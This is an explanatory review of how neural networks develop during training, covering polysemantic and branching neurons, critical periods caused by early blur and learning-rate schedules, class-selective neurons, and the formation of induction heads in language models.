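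Following individual neurons might also be a mistake. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and compared individual neurons with principal components, the directions across many neurons along which activations vary most. They took the components from the finished network and measured how far each had developed at every epoch. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one epoch, while some of the others did not stabilise until the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no such order and no clear division between early and late ones.

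Chen and Bonner conclude that researchers should study components rather than neurons. Their result suggests that a timeline of ten curve neurons could miss an order visible across the whole population. But a principal component need not correspond to anything as recognisable as a curve. Directions taken from the finished network are also poorly suited to finding vestigial structures, or any others that appeared and then disappeared during training.

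### Neurons that branch

Most neurons are harder to describe than curve detectors. For example, a well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation has been superposition. On this view, a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. The grouping would then be largely arbitrary, and even a complete history of the neuron would not explain it.

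In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata proposes that most of these mixtures arise in a more orderly way, as a developing neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. One neuron (in a language model, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*) first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it detected two unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, the natural explanation for such a mixture is the neuron's history.

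Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least comprehensible neurons he could find. He reports that they too were expanding into neighbouring territory. He did not follow the curve detectors, the network's best-understood neurons, so the retraining does not show how they developed.

The essay also describes an intervention on the architecture of InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the old design that had made the later layers "overflow". He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large ones had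 separate neurons for specific kinds.

This comes closer to the cause test than anything in the work on curves, because Cammarata changed a suspected factor and the result changed. It also casts some doubt on the view that the network mixed features because it had too few neurons. Still, the intervention altered several aspects of the design, and it measured how readable the neurons were, which depends on what a person finds easy to interpret, not how often the network gave a wrong answer.

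Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK adds that V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These observations, which come from the finished network, suggest that cats and cars had something in common all along. If the neuron detected V shapes from the start, it never needed to branch. To show that it did branch, Cammarata would need checkpoints in which it responds to cats but not yet to cars, or the reverse.

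In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata's essay distinguishes several reasons why a neuron may look like a mixture, including poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning, branching and superposition. For example, one neuron in a language model mostly responded to "pr" but also to some apparently random strings of characters in web addresses. It looked like a mixture only because nobody had decoded those strings, which were encoded text containing words with "pr".

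### Replies to the essay

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection matters especially for branching, because a researcher with enough ingenuity can find a connection between almost any two things, not just obviously related pairs like "diy" and "do it yourself". Unless someone specifies in advance which new responses count as adjacent, it is hard to see what observation would refute the hypothesis.

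Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. This is a serious problem for anyone tracing an error, because the error may well come from the rare inputs or combinations that a short description leaves out.

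Much of the public excitement was about language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that in a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Mowshowitz notes that the two figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times reports that when Cammarata applied the newer methods to GPT-2 XL, about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. That is still a large increase, and it must come from better tools or looser standards because the network is the same.

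In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They report that most neurons in a finished language model have either one role or one that is far more important than the rest. They wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to another model, which could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a given passage rather than in random text. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Because these measurements come from a finished model, they don't show whether its neurons acquired their roles by branching.

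Errors might be hard to trace even when individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Tracing the history of one wrong answer in the largest model might therefore mean following a great many neurons.

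### Shared features and wrong answers

Branching could produce a systematic error, though nobody appears to have traced a particular misclassification to it. For example, a neuron might begin by detecting the pointed faces of cats and later respond to the fronts of cars as well. If the network still uses the neuron as evidence for "cat", it may misclassify cars photographed from a certain angle. But a mixed neuron is not in itself a fault, because other neurons respond to fur, wheels or windscreens, and together they may separate the two categories well.

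There is better evidence that shared features can cause errors in a finished network. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a way to map what many neurons in an image network represent together. One map showed that a network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by shape, but also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45 per cent of the time. Other altered images exploited feature detectors that the network used for more than one thing, and some fooled it in up to 93 per cent of cases.

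The wok error is systematic, and the researchers predicted it from the network's internal features before they produced it. The probable cause is that woks appear with noodles more often than frying pans do in the training photographs, but testing this would require retraining the network on different photographs. The researchers did not follow the noodle feature through training. They also produced the errors by editing pictures, so the success rates do not measure how often the network confuses woks and frying pans in ordinary photographs.

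Researchers could use Cammarata's retrained networks to look for such an error in unedited photographs. They could choose a neuron that acquires a second response during training and check whether the network begins to confuse the two corresponding categories at about the same time. If the neuron causes the confusion, ablating it should reduce the confusion after the second response appears but have little effect before then. If the confusion also disappeared in the version with the improved architecture, that would be evidence that the old design caused both the error and the neuron's second response.

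## Critical periods in early training

The lower layers of image networks, where curve detectors sit, seem to form early, and several researchers have deliberately disturbed this stage of training. The idea of a critical period comes from neuroscience. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens with one eye sewn shut for the first three months of life stayed blind in that eye, whereas similar or harsher treatment had no such effect on adult cats. In a network, a critical period is an early stretch of training during which damage to the data has lasting effects on the finished network. Researchers can learn more about these effects by causing the damage themselves than by comparing checkpoints alone.

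### Blurred images at the start

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated the effect of a cataract on image networks by blurring their training images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained on the original photographs for 300 more epochs, so that every network saw the same number of clear images.

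A network that never saw blurred images misclassified about 6.4 per cent of the test photographs. Blurring the training images for more than about 60 epochs made the final network much worse, and after 140 blurred epochs its error exceeded 18 per cent. To separate the effect of the blur's timing from that of its length, the researchers also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most damage in the middle of the period when a normal network improves fastest, and almost none once the test error had levelled off.

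Networks trained on upside-down photographs for more than 100 epochs recovered quickly, as did networks trained with the category labels swapped around. Replacing the photographs with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because it teaches the network that images have no fine structure.

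The filters in the network's first layer support this idea. In a normal network, many of them respond to fine detail. In a network trained only on blurred images, all of them were smooth, and they stayed smooth when the researchers removed the blur after the critical period. A network without fine-detail filters would have trouble using fine detail, which could plausibly explain the extra errors. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by copying filters from a normal network into one trained on blurred images.

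### Information in the weights

Achille and colleagues proposed that a network divides its resources among its layers early in training and later has difficulty changing that division. To measure this, they added random noise to the connections and used training to set the amount for each one, with a penalty for keeping the noise low. A connection that tolerates much noise carries little information. In the simplest case, a connection's information is proportional to −ln(noise variance), which is 0 for a variance of 1 and about 4.6 for a variance of 0.01. The final version of the paper uses a related quantity, Fisher information, which is high when small changes to the weights greatly change the network's output.

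The information in the weights rose quickly while the network was learning fast, then fell as the error levelled off. The researchers interpret the fall as the network discarding information that was no longer useful. The middle layers held most of the information when the network was trained without blur, but with blur most of it was in layer 6, near the output, where each neuron responds to a larger part of the image. The middle layers recovered some of their share if the blur was removed early, but still held little information if it was removed late.

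The final version also compares the information at each epoch with the network's sensitivity to blur at that epoch. If *S*(*t*) is the increase in final error caused by a short deficit starting at epoch *t*, the fitted curve for the Fisher information is

*F*(*t*) = *a* × exp(*c* × *S*(*t*)) + *b*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are free constants. The match is suggestive, but it is a correlation in time, and a curve with three adjustable constants could fit many quantities that peak early in training. The researchers changed the images and watched the information respond. They did not change the information itself, so its fall may accompany the network's loss of flexibility without causing it.

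Researchers still use this measure to divide training into phases. *Understanding the Learning Phases in Self-Supervised Learning via Critical Periods* applies it to networks trained without labels and reports that the end of the apparent critical period coincided with the checkpoints that transferred best to a broad range of new tasks.

### Competition between two pathways

Image networks are too complicated for anyone to calculate how they will learn. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) therefore studied networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. A single layer of this kind can compute anything that several can, but a network with several layers learns differently because its output depends on the product of their weights.

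Their model has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Take a simplified case with one feature, which the pathways must together represent with a strength of 10. Each pathway has *D* layers with one weight per layer, and all the weights within a pathway are equal: *a* in pathway A and *b* in pathway B. The pathways then contribute *a*ᴰ and *b*ᴰ, and training changes *a* at the rate

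*a*ᴰ⁻¹ × (10 − *a*ᴰ − *b*ᴰ)

The rate for *b* is the same with *b*ᴰ⁻¹ in front. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The factor in front depends on the pathway's own weights, so in a deep network the pathway that is ahead grows faster. Suppose that someone blocks pathway B for a while at the start, so that *a* has reached 0.2 when *b* is still 0.1. After the block ends, training finishes like this:

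| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Once the contributions add up to 10, the error is zero and neither pathway changes any further, so blocking B at that point has no effect. Depth and competition are therefore enough to produce a critical period, even if the learning rate never falls.

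Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with four layers in each pathway and several features to learn. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. In another experiment, with three layers in each pathway, they permanently removed one feature from the unblocked pathway. The blocked pathway later learned that feature and no others. It could evidently still learn, but the unblocked pathway already accounted for the remaining features.

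This mechanism convincingly explains how the two pathways divide the work, but the network gives the same answers whichever pathway dominates. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also points out that these critical periods depend on defects deliberately introduced into one half of the network. Neither half would have such a head start in ordinary training.

Kleinman and colleagues studied wrong answers with a different task, in which a linear network fills in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. The correct table combined five underlying patterns, and the network was trained on 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. If the network had first trained for long enough on a table made from ten patterns, it filled in the five-pattern table less accurately, and deeper networks lost more accuracy. A single-layer network was unaffected, but only because it cannot predict missing entries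 at all. When the researchers provided 3,000 or 4,000 entries, the early training no longer reduced accuracy. In this model, early training has a lasting effect on the answers only when more than one solution fits the later data.

The same researchers had already studied competition in ordinary image networks in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023). Their networks processed the left and right halves of each photograph in separate pathways. If the right half was blurred for long enough, the neurons in the last layer before the output responded only to the left half, even after 180 epochs of clear images on both sides. Accuracy fell much less because the left half was usually enough to identify the object, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

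Another experiment in the same paper changed the training objective. A network that classified actions from two frames of a video lost up to 20 per cent in final accuracy if the frames came from unrelated videos early in training. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of each frame with help from the other was much less sensitive to this. The result supports competition as the cause, since reconstruction trains the network to use both frames, but the two networks also differed in other aspects of their training.

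### Restarting the learning rate

In the main blur experiment, the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3 per cent every epoch. By epoch 140 it was 0.05 × 0.97¹⁴⁰, or about 0.0007. A network that first saw clear photographs at that point had a learning rate about 70 times lower than a normal network has at the start of training.

Achille and colleagues considered whether the falling learning rate had caused the critical period. They pointed out that networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered under the same schedule. They also trained networks at a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the constant rate was 0.001, which the normal schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs. Their control therefore showed that a critical period can occur when the rate is low throughout, but not what would happen if the rate were high when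 the clear images arrived.

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the original effect in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with a starting learning rate of 0.1 and 160 epochs of clear images after the blur. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the blur ended almost closed the gap between the damaged network and a normal one, and higher restart rates gave better recovery. Resetting it to 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs made the final network worse, because the ordinary schedule would still have used a much higher rate at that point. The schedule is therefore clearly part of the cause.

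Google DeepMind researchers had come to a similar view a few months earlier. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, treat critical periods as one example of "primacy bias", in which early data make a network generalise worse on later data. They argue that the size of each update matters relative to the size of the weights. In networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow in proportion, the effective learning rate under ordinary gradient descent is

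η / ‖*w*‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights. If that length doubles, the effective rate falls to a quarter of its previous value, so even a constant learning rate does not guarantee that the network keeps learning at the same pace.

Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. Networks that start with less data usually end up less accurate. When the researchers kept the weights at a fixed length and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, networks that had started with 10 per cent of the data did as well as those that had started with all of it. The researchers did not test blur, but Pawlak found that restarting the learning rate completely closed the same kind of gap.

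Other settings affect when the critical period ends. *Epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small replication of the blur experiment. With 128 photographs in each training step, the period ended between epochs 80 and 100, and with 64 it ended between epochs 120 and 160. The post's explanation is that smaller batches make training noisier, so the network can still leave a poor solution later on. *A critical period for developing face recognition* attributes a critical period in face-recognition networks to the learning rate, and reports partial recovery when a damaged network learns to imitate another one.

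### Is the period critical?

Neuroscientists sometimes distinguish critical periods, whose effects are irreversible, from sensitive periods, when the brain is unusually easy to change but the changes can be undone. By that standard, the blur experiment mostly revealed a sensitive period, because the harm lasts under the usual schedule but a different schedule removes nearly all of it.

The falling learning rate is not enough to cause lasting harm by itself either, because networks trained on the same schedule recovered from upside-down photographs. The lasting harm seems to require both early layers that formed without fine detail and a learning rate too low to rebuild them. Restarting the rate is also a slow repair, since Pawlak's networks trained for another 160 epochs after the blur, as long as it takes to train a normal network from scratch.

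The dispute also matters to neuroscience, where researchers have usually attributed critical periods to biochemical changes in the ageing brain. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech networks keep traces of a language they were exposed to early and then lost, even though their plasticity (how readily they can change) stays constant. It argues that researchers should show that such an effect exceeds what ordinary learning produces before attributing it to biological maturation.

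Whether early blur harms a network also depends on the test. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) began training on CIFAR-10 with 13 epochs of strong blur and 27 of weaker blur, followed by 160 epochs of mostly clear images. The networks were slightly less accurate on clear photographs but made up to 8.3 per cent fewer errors on photographs with noise, fog and other corruptions. Smooth filters that look like damage in one experiment may therefore be useful in another. However, by Raj and colleagues' formula, a fifth of the photographs in the last 160 epochs were still blurred, so the benefit may not come from the early blur alone.

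### Neurons that favour one category

The blur experiments describe changes in whole layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked at the neurons of ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A class-selective neuron is one that responds much more strongly to one category, or class, than to the rest. The researchers measured this with a class selectivity index:

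SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest + ε)

Here μmax is the neuron's average activation on the category that activates it most, μrest is its average across all the others, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on photographs of goldfish and 0.3 on everything else has an index of 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every category scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores almost 1. The index is not very informative about neurons that help with many categories. A neuron that responded equally to all animals, for example, would score low however useful it was.

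Class-selective neurons had puzzled researchers because finished networks contain many of them but don't seem to depend on them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy. In another network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues also found that, in the early and middle layers of a finished ResNet-50, ablating the most selective neurons did less damage than ablating neurons at random.

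Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers. This difference makes sense because the last layers have to output a category. Checkpoints saved ten times per epoch showed that the rise had begun within the first 2,000 batches of photographs, so a researcher with only one checkpoint per epoch would have missed most of it.

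To find out when the selective neurons mattered, the researchers ablated neurons at different epochs, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, removing selective neurons was more harmful in the first epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the third group. Random ablation was about equally harmful throughout training and more harmful than selective ablation at every epoch, so the selective neurons were never the most important ones in those layers.

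### Suppressing selectivity

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such neurons. To test that, Ranadive and colleagues adapted the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos:

loss = classification loss + 20 × average selectivity

Penalising selectivity in only the early and middle layers from the start of training (epoch 0) made the network learn much less well. When the penalty began at epoch 5, after the burst of selectivity, the network was almost as accurate as one without a penalty. Starting it at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 was also nearly harmless, so only the first epoch seemed to matter.

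The penalty was large. With a factor of 20, an average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss of a network guessing among 1,000 categories (about 6.9). A penalty with a factor of 1 made little difference even when it began at epoch 0. But the strong penalty did little harm when it began later, so its size alone cannot explain the result. Encouraging extra selectivity in the first epochs also made the networks worse.

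These results differ from the blur experiment in that missing the early burst of selectivity did no permanent damage. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network recovered by about epoch 20. Lasting harm occurred only when the penalty began at the start and stayed on. In the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the early burst appeared only in the later layers, but suppressing selectivity from epoch 0 still hurt both networks. This makes it harder to argue that a network needs the burst in its earliest layers.

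Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective neurons help at the start of training by providing a shortcut. In the first epochs, activations in the early layers closely resemble those in the later ones, and ResNet-50 has connections that skip over layers. The later layers may therefore rely on crude category detectors in the early layers until they develop something better. The resemblance fades at about the same time as the selectivity, which fits this explanation but does not test it.

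The researchers conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are vestigial. These neurons are the best-documented example of vestigial structure in a network, because there is evidence both that they were useful early on and that they matter less later. However, nobody has shown that the neurons that are selective at the end of training are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch. The reported selectivity values are averages over groups of layers, and neurons can change roles during training. If the neurons are different, something must keep producing selective neurons, and the ones in the finished network would not be leftovers from early training.

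### Confusions between particular categories

In the blur experiment, the rise in error from 6.4 to 18 per cent amounts to more than 1,100 additional mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. Achille and colleagues did not analyse which photographs these were. In the selectivity experiments, the one result about particular answers was that networks trained with the penalty from the start named a few categories too often. This bias disappeared after the first few epochs, and the researchers did not trace it to any neurons.

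Pawlak came closer to explaining a systematic error by damaging the images in only some of the ten categories. After this treatment, networks often confused the damaged categories with the undamaged ones. When Pawlak damaged half the categories, networks often made this mistake in both directions, but they did not confuse the undamaged categories with one another any more than usual.

A simple possible explanation is that, during the early stage, the network could tell which half of the categories a photograph came from just by checking whether it was damaged. If all the cats were damaged and none of the dogs were, it did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The categories may also have contributed. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, cats and dogs, cars and trucks, and deer and horses fall into opposite halves, so the split separated pairs that are already easy to confuse. Pawlak did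 not test either possibility. One way to do so would be to damage half the photographs in every category, so that damage no longer indicated which half of the categories a photograph came from.

These confusions pass part of the cause test, because networks trained without the damage did not show them to the same extent. Changing the learning rate affected the confusions less than it affected the general loss of accuracy. Pawlak had caused the damage and knew where to look for its effects. Someone who had not caused it might not notice the confusions, because overall accuracy can stay high while they persist. Pawlak did not look for the neurons or filters responsible, so the mechanism and its history are unknown.

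## Induction heads and the sudden rise of in-context learning

Induction heads are attention heads that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Researchers understood this mechanism first and then used checkpoints to find out when it formed, whereas Pawlak's confusions between categories have a known cause in the data but no known mechanism. Induction heads are the best-known case of a phase change in language models, though researchers have reported others, such as sudden gains in grammar and delayed generalisation in arithmetic.

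### How two heads copy a pattern

For each token, an attention head scores that token's position and every earlier one. Each score comes from comparing two lists of numbers, a query computed at the current token and a key computed at the position being scored. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, then gathers information from each position in proportion to its share.

Suppose that a model has read "Mr Finch thanked Ada and Mr", with one token per word. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current position:

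| Position | Token | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none |
| 2 | Finch | comes after "Mr" |
| 3 | thanked | comes after "Finch" |
| 4 | Ada | comes after "thanked" |
| 5 | and | comes after "Ada" |
| 6 | Mr | comes after "and" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Mr", its query matches any key that contains "comes after Mr", and only the key at position 2 does. If that match scores 4 and the other five positions score 0, the attention weight on "Finch" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 5), or about 0.92. The head then raises the probability of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "Finch".

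Neither head stores anything about the name Finch, so the circuit also works on sequences that did not appear in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by testing attention heads on a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated. A head qualifies if, when a token recurs, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Some heads that qualified could do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion weights, one also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence.

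### The phase change

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text it is currently reading, without any change to its weights. Researchers often measure it by putting a few solved examples of a task in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a more general measure, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

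If the loss is 2.9 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. That means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

They followed this score through the training of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, some with only attention heads and some with MLPs (layers of neurons) as well. Each small model had 200 checkpoints, 50 steps apart. The full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion weights, had about 15 checkpoints each.

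In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the two positions grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. This happened after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones. Induction heads formed during the same period. The loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head circuit, had no bump and never learned much from context.

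The final difference of 0.4 was about the same in a tiny model as in one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The score therefore doesn't measure everything a model learns from context.

The shared timing could have had some other cause. In the small models, for instance, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside the window. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. In these "smeared key" models, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

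new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

The model learns the value of *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. If *s* is 0.2, the key at "Finch" consists mostly of the key for "Mr", so a head can find "Finch" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this modification went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The learning rate cannot explain the difference, because the unmodified models had the same schedule.

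### Small models and large ones

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, ablating the heads also reduced in-context learning, but it is harder to tell whether they account for most of it, because heads and MLPs can work together.

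Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. Their case for those models relies on timing, measured at few checkpoints, and on the similarity to small models. They acknowledge that other circuits combining heads from different layers may form during the same period of training, and that larger models have room for more of them. Later work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) attributes learning from solved examples to different heads, called function vector heads. Induction heads may therefore explain much less of in-context learning in large models than in small ones.

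Experiments on artificial tasks have isolated the circuit more cleanly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to choose the correct one of two labels in its context. It first learned to pick one of the two at random, then suddenly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct connections from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but those connections had helped reduce the loss at earlier checkpoints.

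*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a small model to 19 quantities. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster, so nothing else had to develop first, at least in this model.

### Stages that the loss hides

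Hoogland's group at Timaeus looked for changes too small to appear as a bump in the loss. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a local version of the complexity measure λ from singular learning theory. The LLC is low when many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the current one, and high when the weights have to be set precisely.

Let *V*(*t*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *t* of the current loss. As *t* shrinks towards zero, the LLC is

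λ = −log₂ [*V*(*t*/2) / *V*(*t*)]

For example, take a network with two weights, *x* and *y*, both currently zero. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², the settings whose loss is within *t* of its current value fill a circle of area π*t*. Halving *t* halves the area, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is *x*², *y* has no effect on it, and the settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √*t*. Halving *t* leaves about 71 per cent of the strip, so the LLC is 0.5.

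Nobody can measure this volume directly in a real network. Researchers instead make small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the loss low, and estimate the LLC from the average rise in loss:

estimated λ = *n*β × (average loss after the changes − current loss)

Here *n* is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the procedure favours a low loss. The estimate assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, acknowledge this and trust the order of two estimates more than their exact values.

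The group used the LLC to help divide the training of a two-layer attention-only model into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer common sequences, including some with gaps. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the model converged in the fifth. The sudden gain in in-context learning therefore depended partly on previous-token heads, which had begun to form earlier.

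Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of each head by varying only that head's weights. Heads that ended up with the same role had similar LLC curves throughout training. Two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on general text but different ones on code, and ablation confirmed that one of them mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. Some heads changed roles during training. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple common sequences.

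The LLC is useful for finding when and where something changed, but identifying what changed still required ablation and examining closely what the heads attended to.

### What brings the circuit on

Aoyama and colleagues retrained models on altered data to find out which properties of text lead models to form induction heads. They considered the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs of adjacent tokens, A B. Frequency is the share of tokens at which A appears again after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B follows the repeated A.

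The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set these two properties to different values and trained 60 two-layer models. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

If 10 per cent of tokens offer a chance to copy, B has to follow about 37 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent do, B has to follow about 89 per cent of the time. The total number of repeated pairs was not enough to predict the result. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, which gives the same number of pairs.

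Natural text gave similar results. Induction heads were weaker when fewer passages contained repeated pairs, and none formed when only 30 per cent did. But repetition alone was not enough. In an artificial language where each token was independent of the one before it, even frequent and reliable repeats did not produce induction heads by the main measure, though other measures showed partial signs of them.

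The timing depended mainly on how much text the model saw at each update. If *B* is the number of passages in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in a passage, the number of updates *U* before induction heads emerge is given by

ln *U* = 13.26 − 0.37 ln *B* − 0.62 ln *C*

With passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 passages and about 780 for batches of 512. With larger batches, the circuit forms after fewer updates but more text, here about 400 million tokens instead of 46 million. The formula fitted models of up to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. This may explain why models of such different sizes changed in much the same window in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues, who used about a million tokens per step for all of them early in training.

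For small models, induction heads pass all three tests. Ablation establishes the mechanism, checkpoints establish the history, and retraining establishes the cause. However, the behaviour explained here is a useful ability rather than an error.

### The same circuit with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows a circuit that contains induction heads through the whole training of several Pythia models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. Other heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads, which copy the remaining name into the answer.

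The heads responsible changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. The model kept doing the task because other heads took over.

To check whether the model was still using the same algorithm, the researchers compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating every head that could have supplied the same information. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70 per cent of it for the final step. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The researchers warn that they might be less stable on harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways.

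The set of heads that perform induction also changes during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the heads that passed its test for induction when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. In each of three models with about a billion active weights, only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. In one of the models, OLMoE, the two strongest early heads initially gave the correct position more than 150 times as much attention as an even spread would have. By the end of training, this had fallen to three times or less.

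Some of these heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever it is, and ablating them no longer affected copying. Others switched to detecting repeated tokens, but copying still depended on them. Judged by attention patterns alone, the second group would have seemed to have left the circuit.

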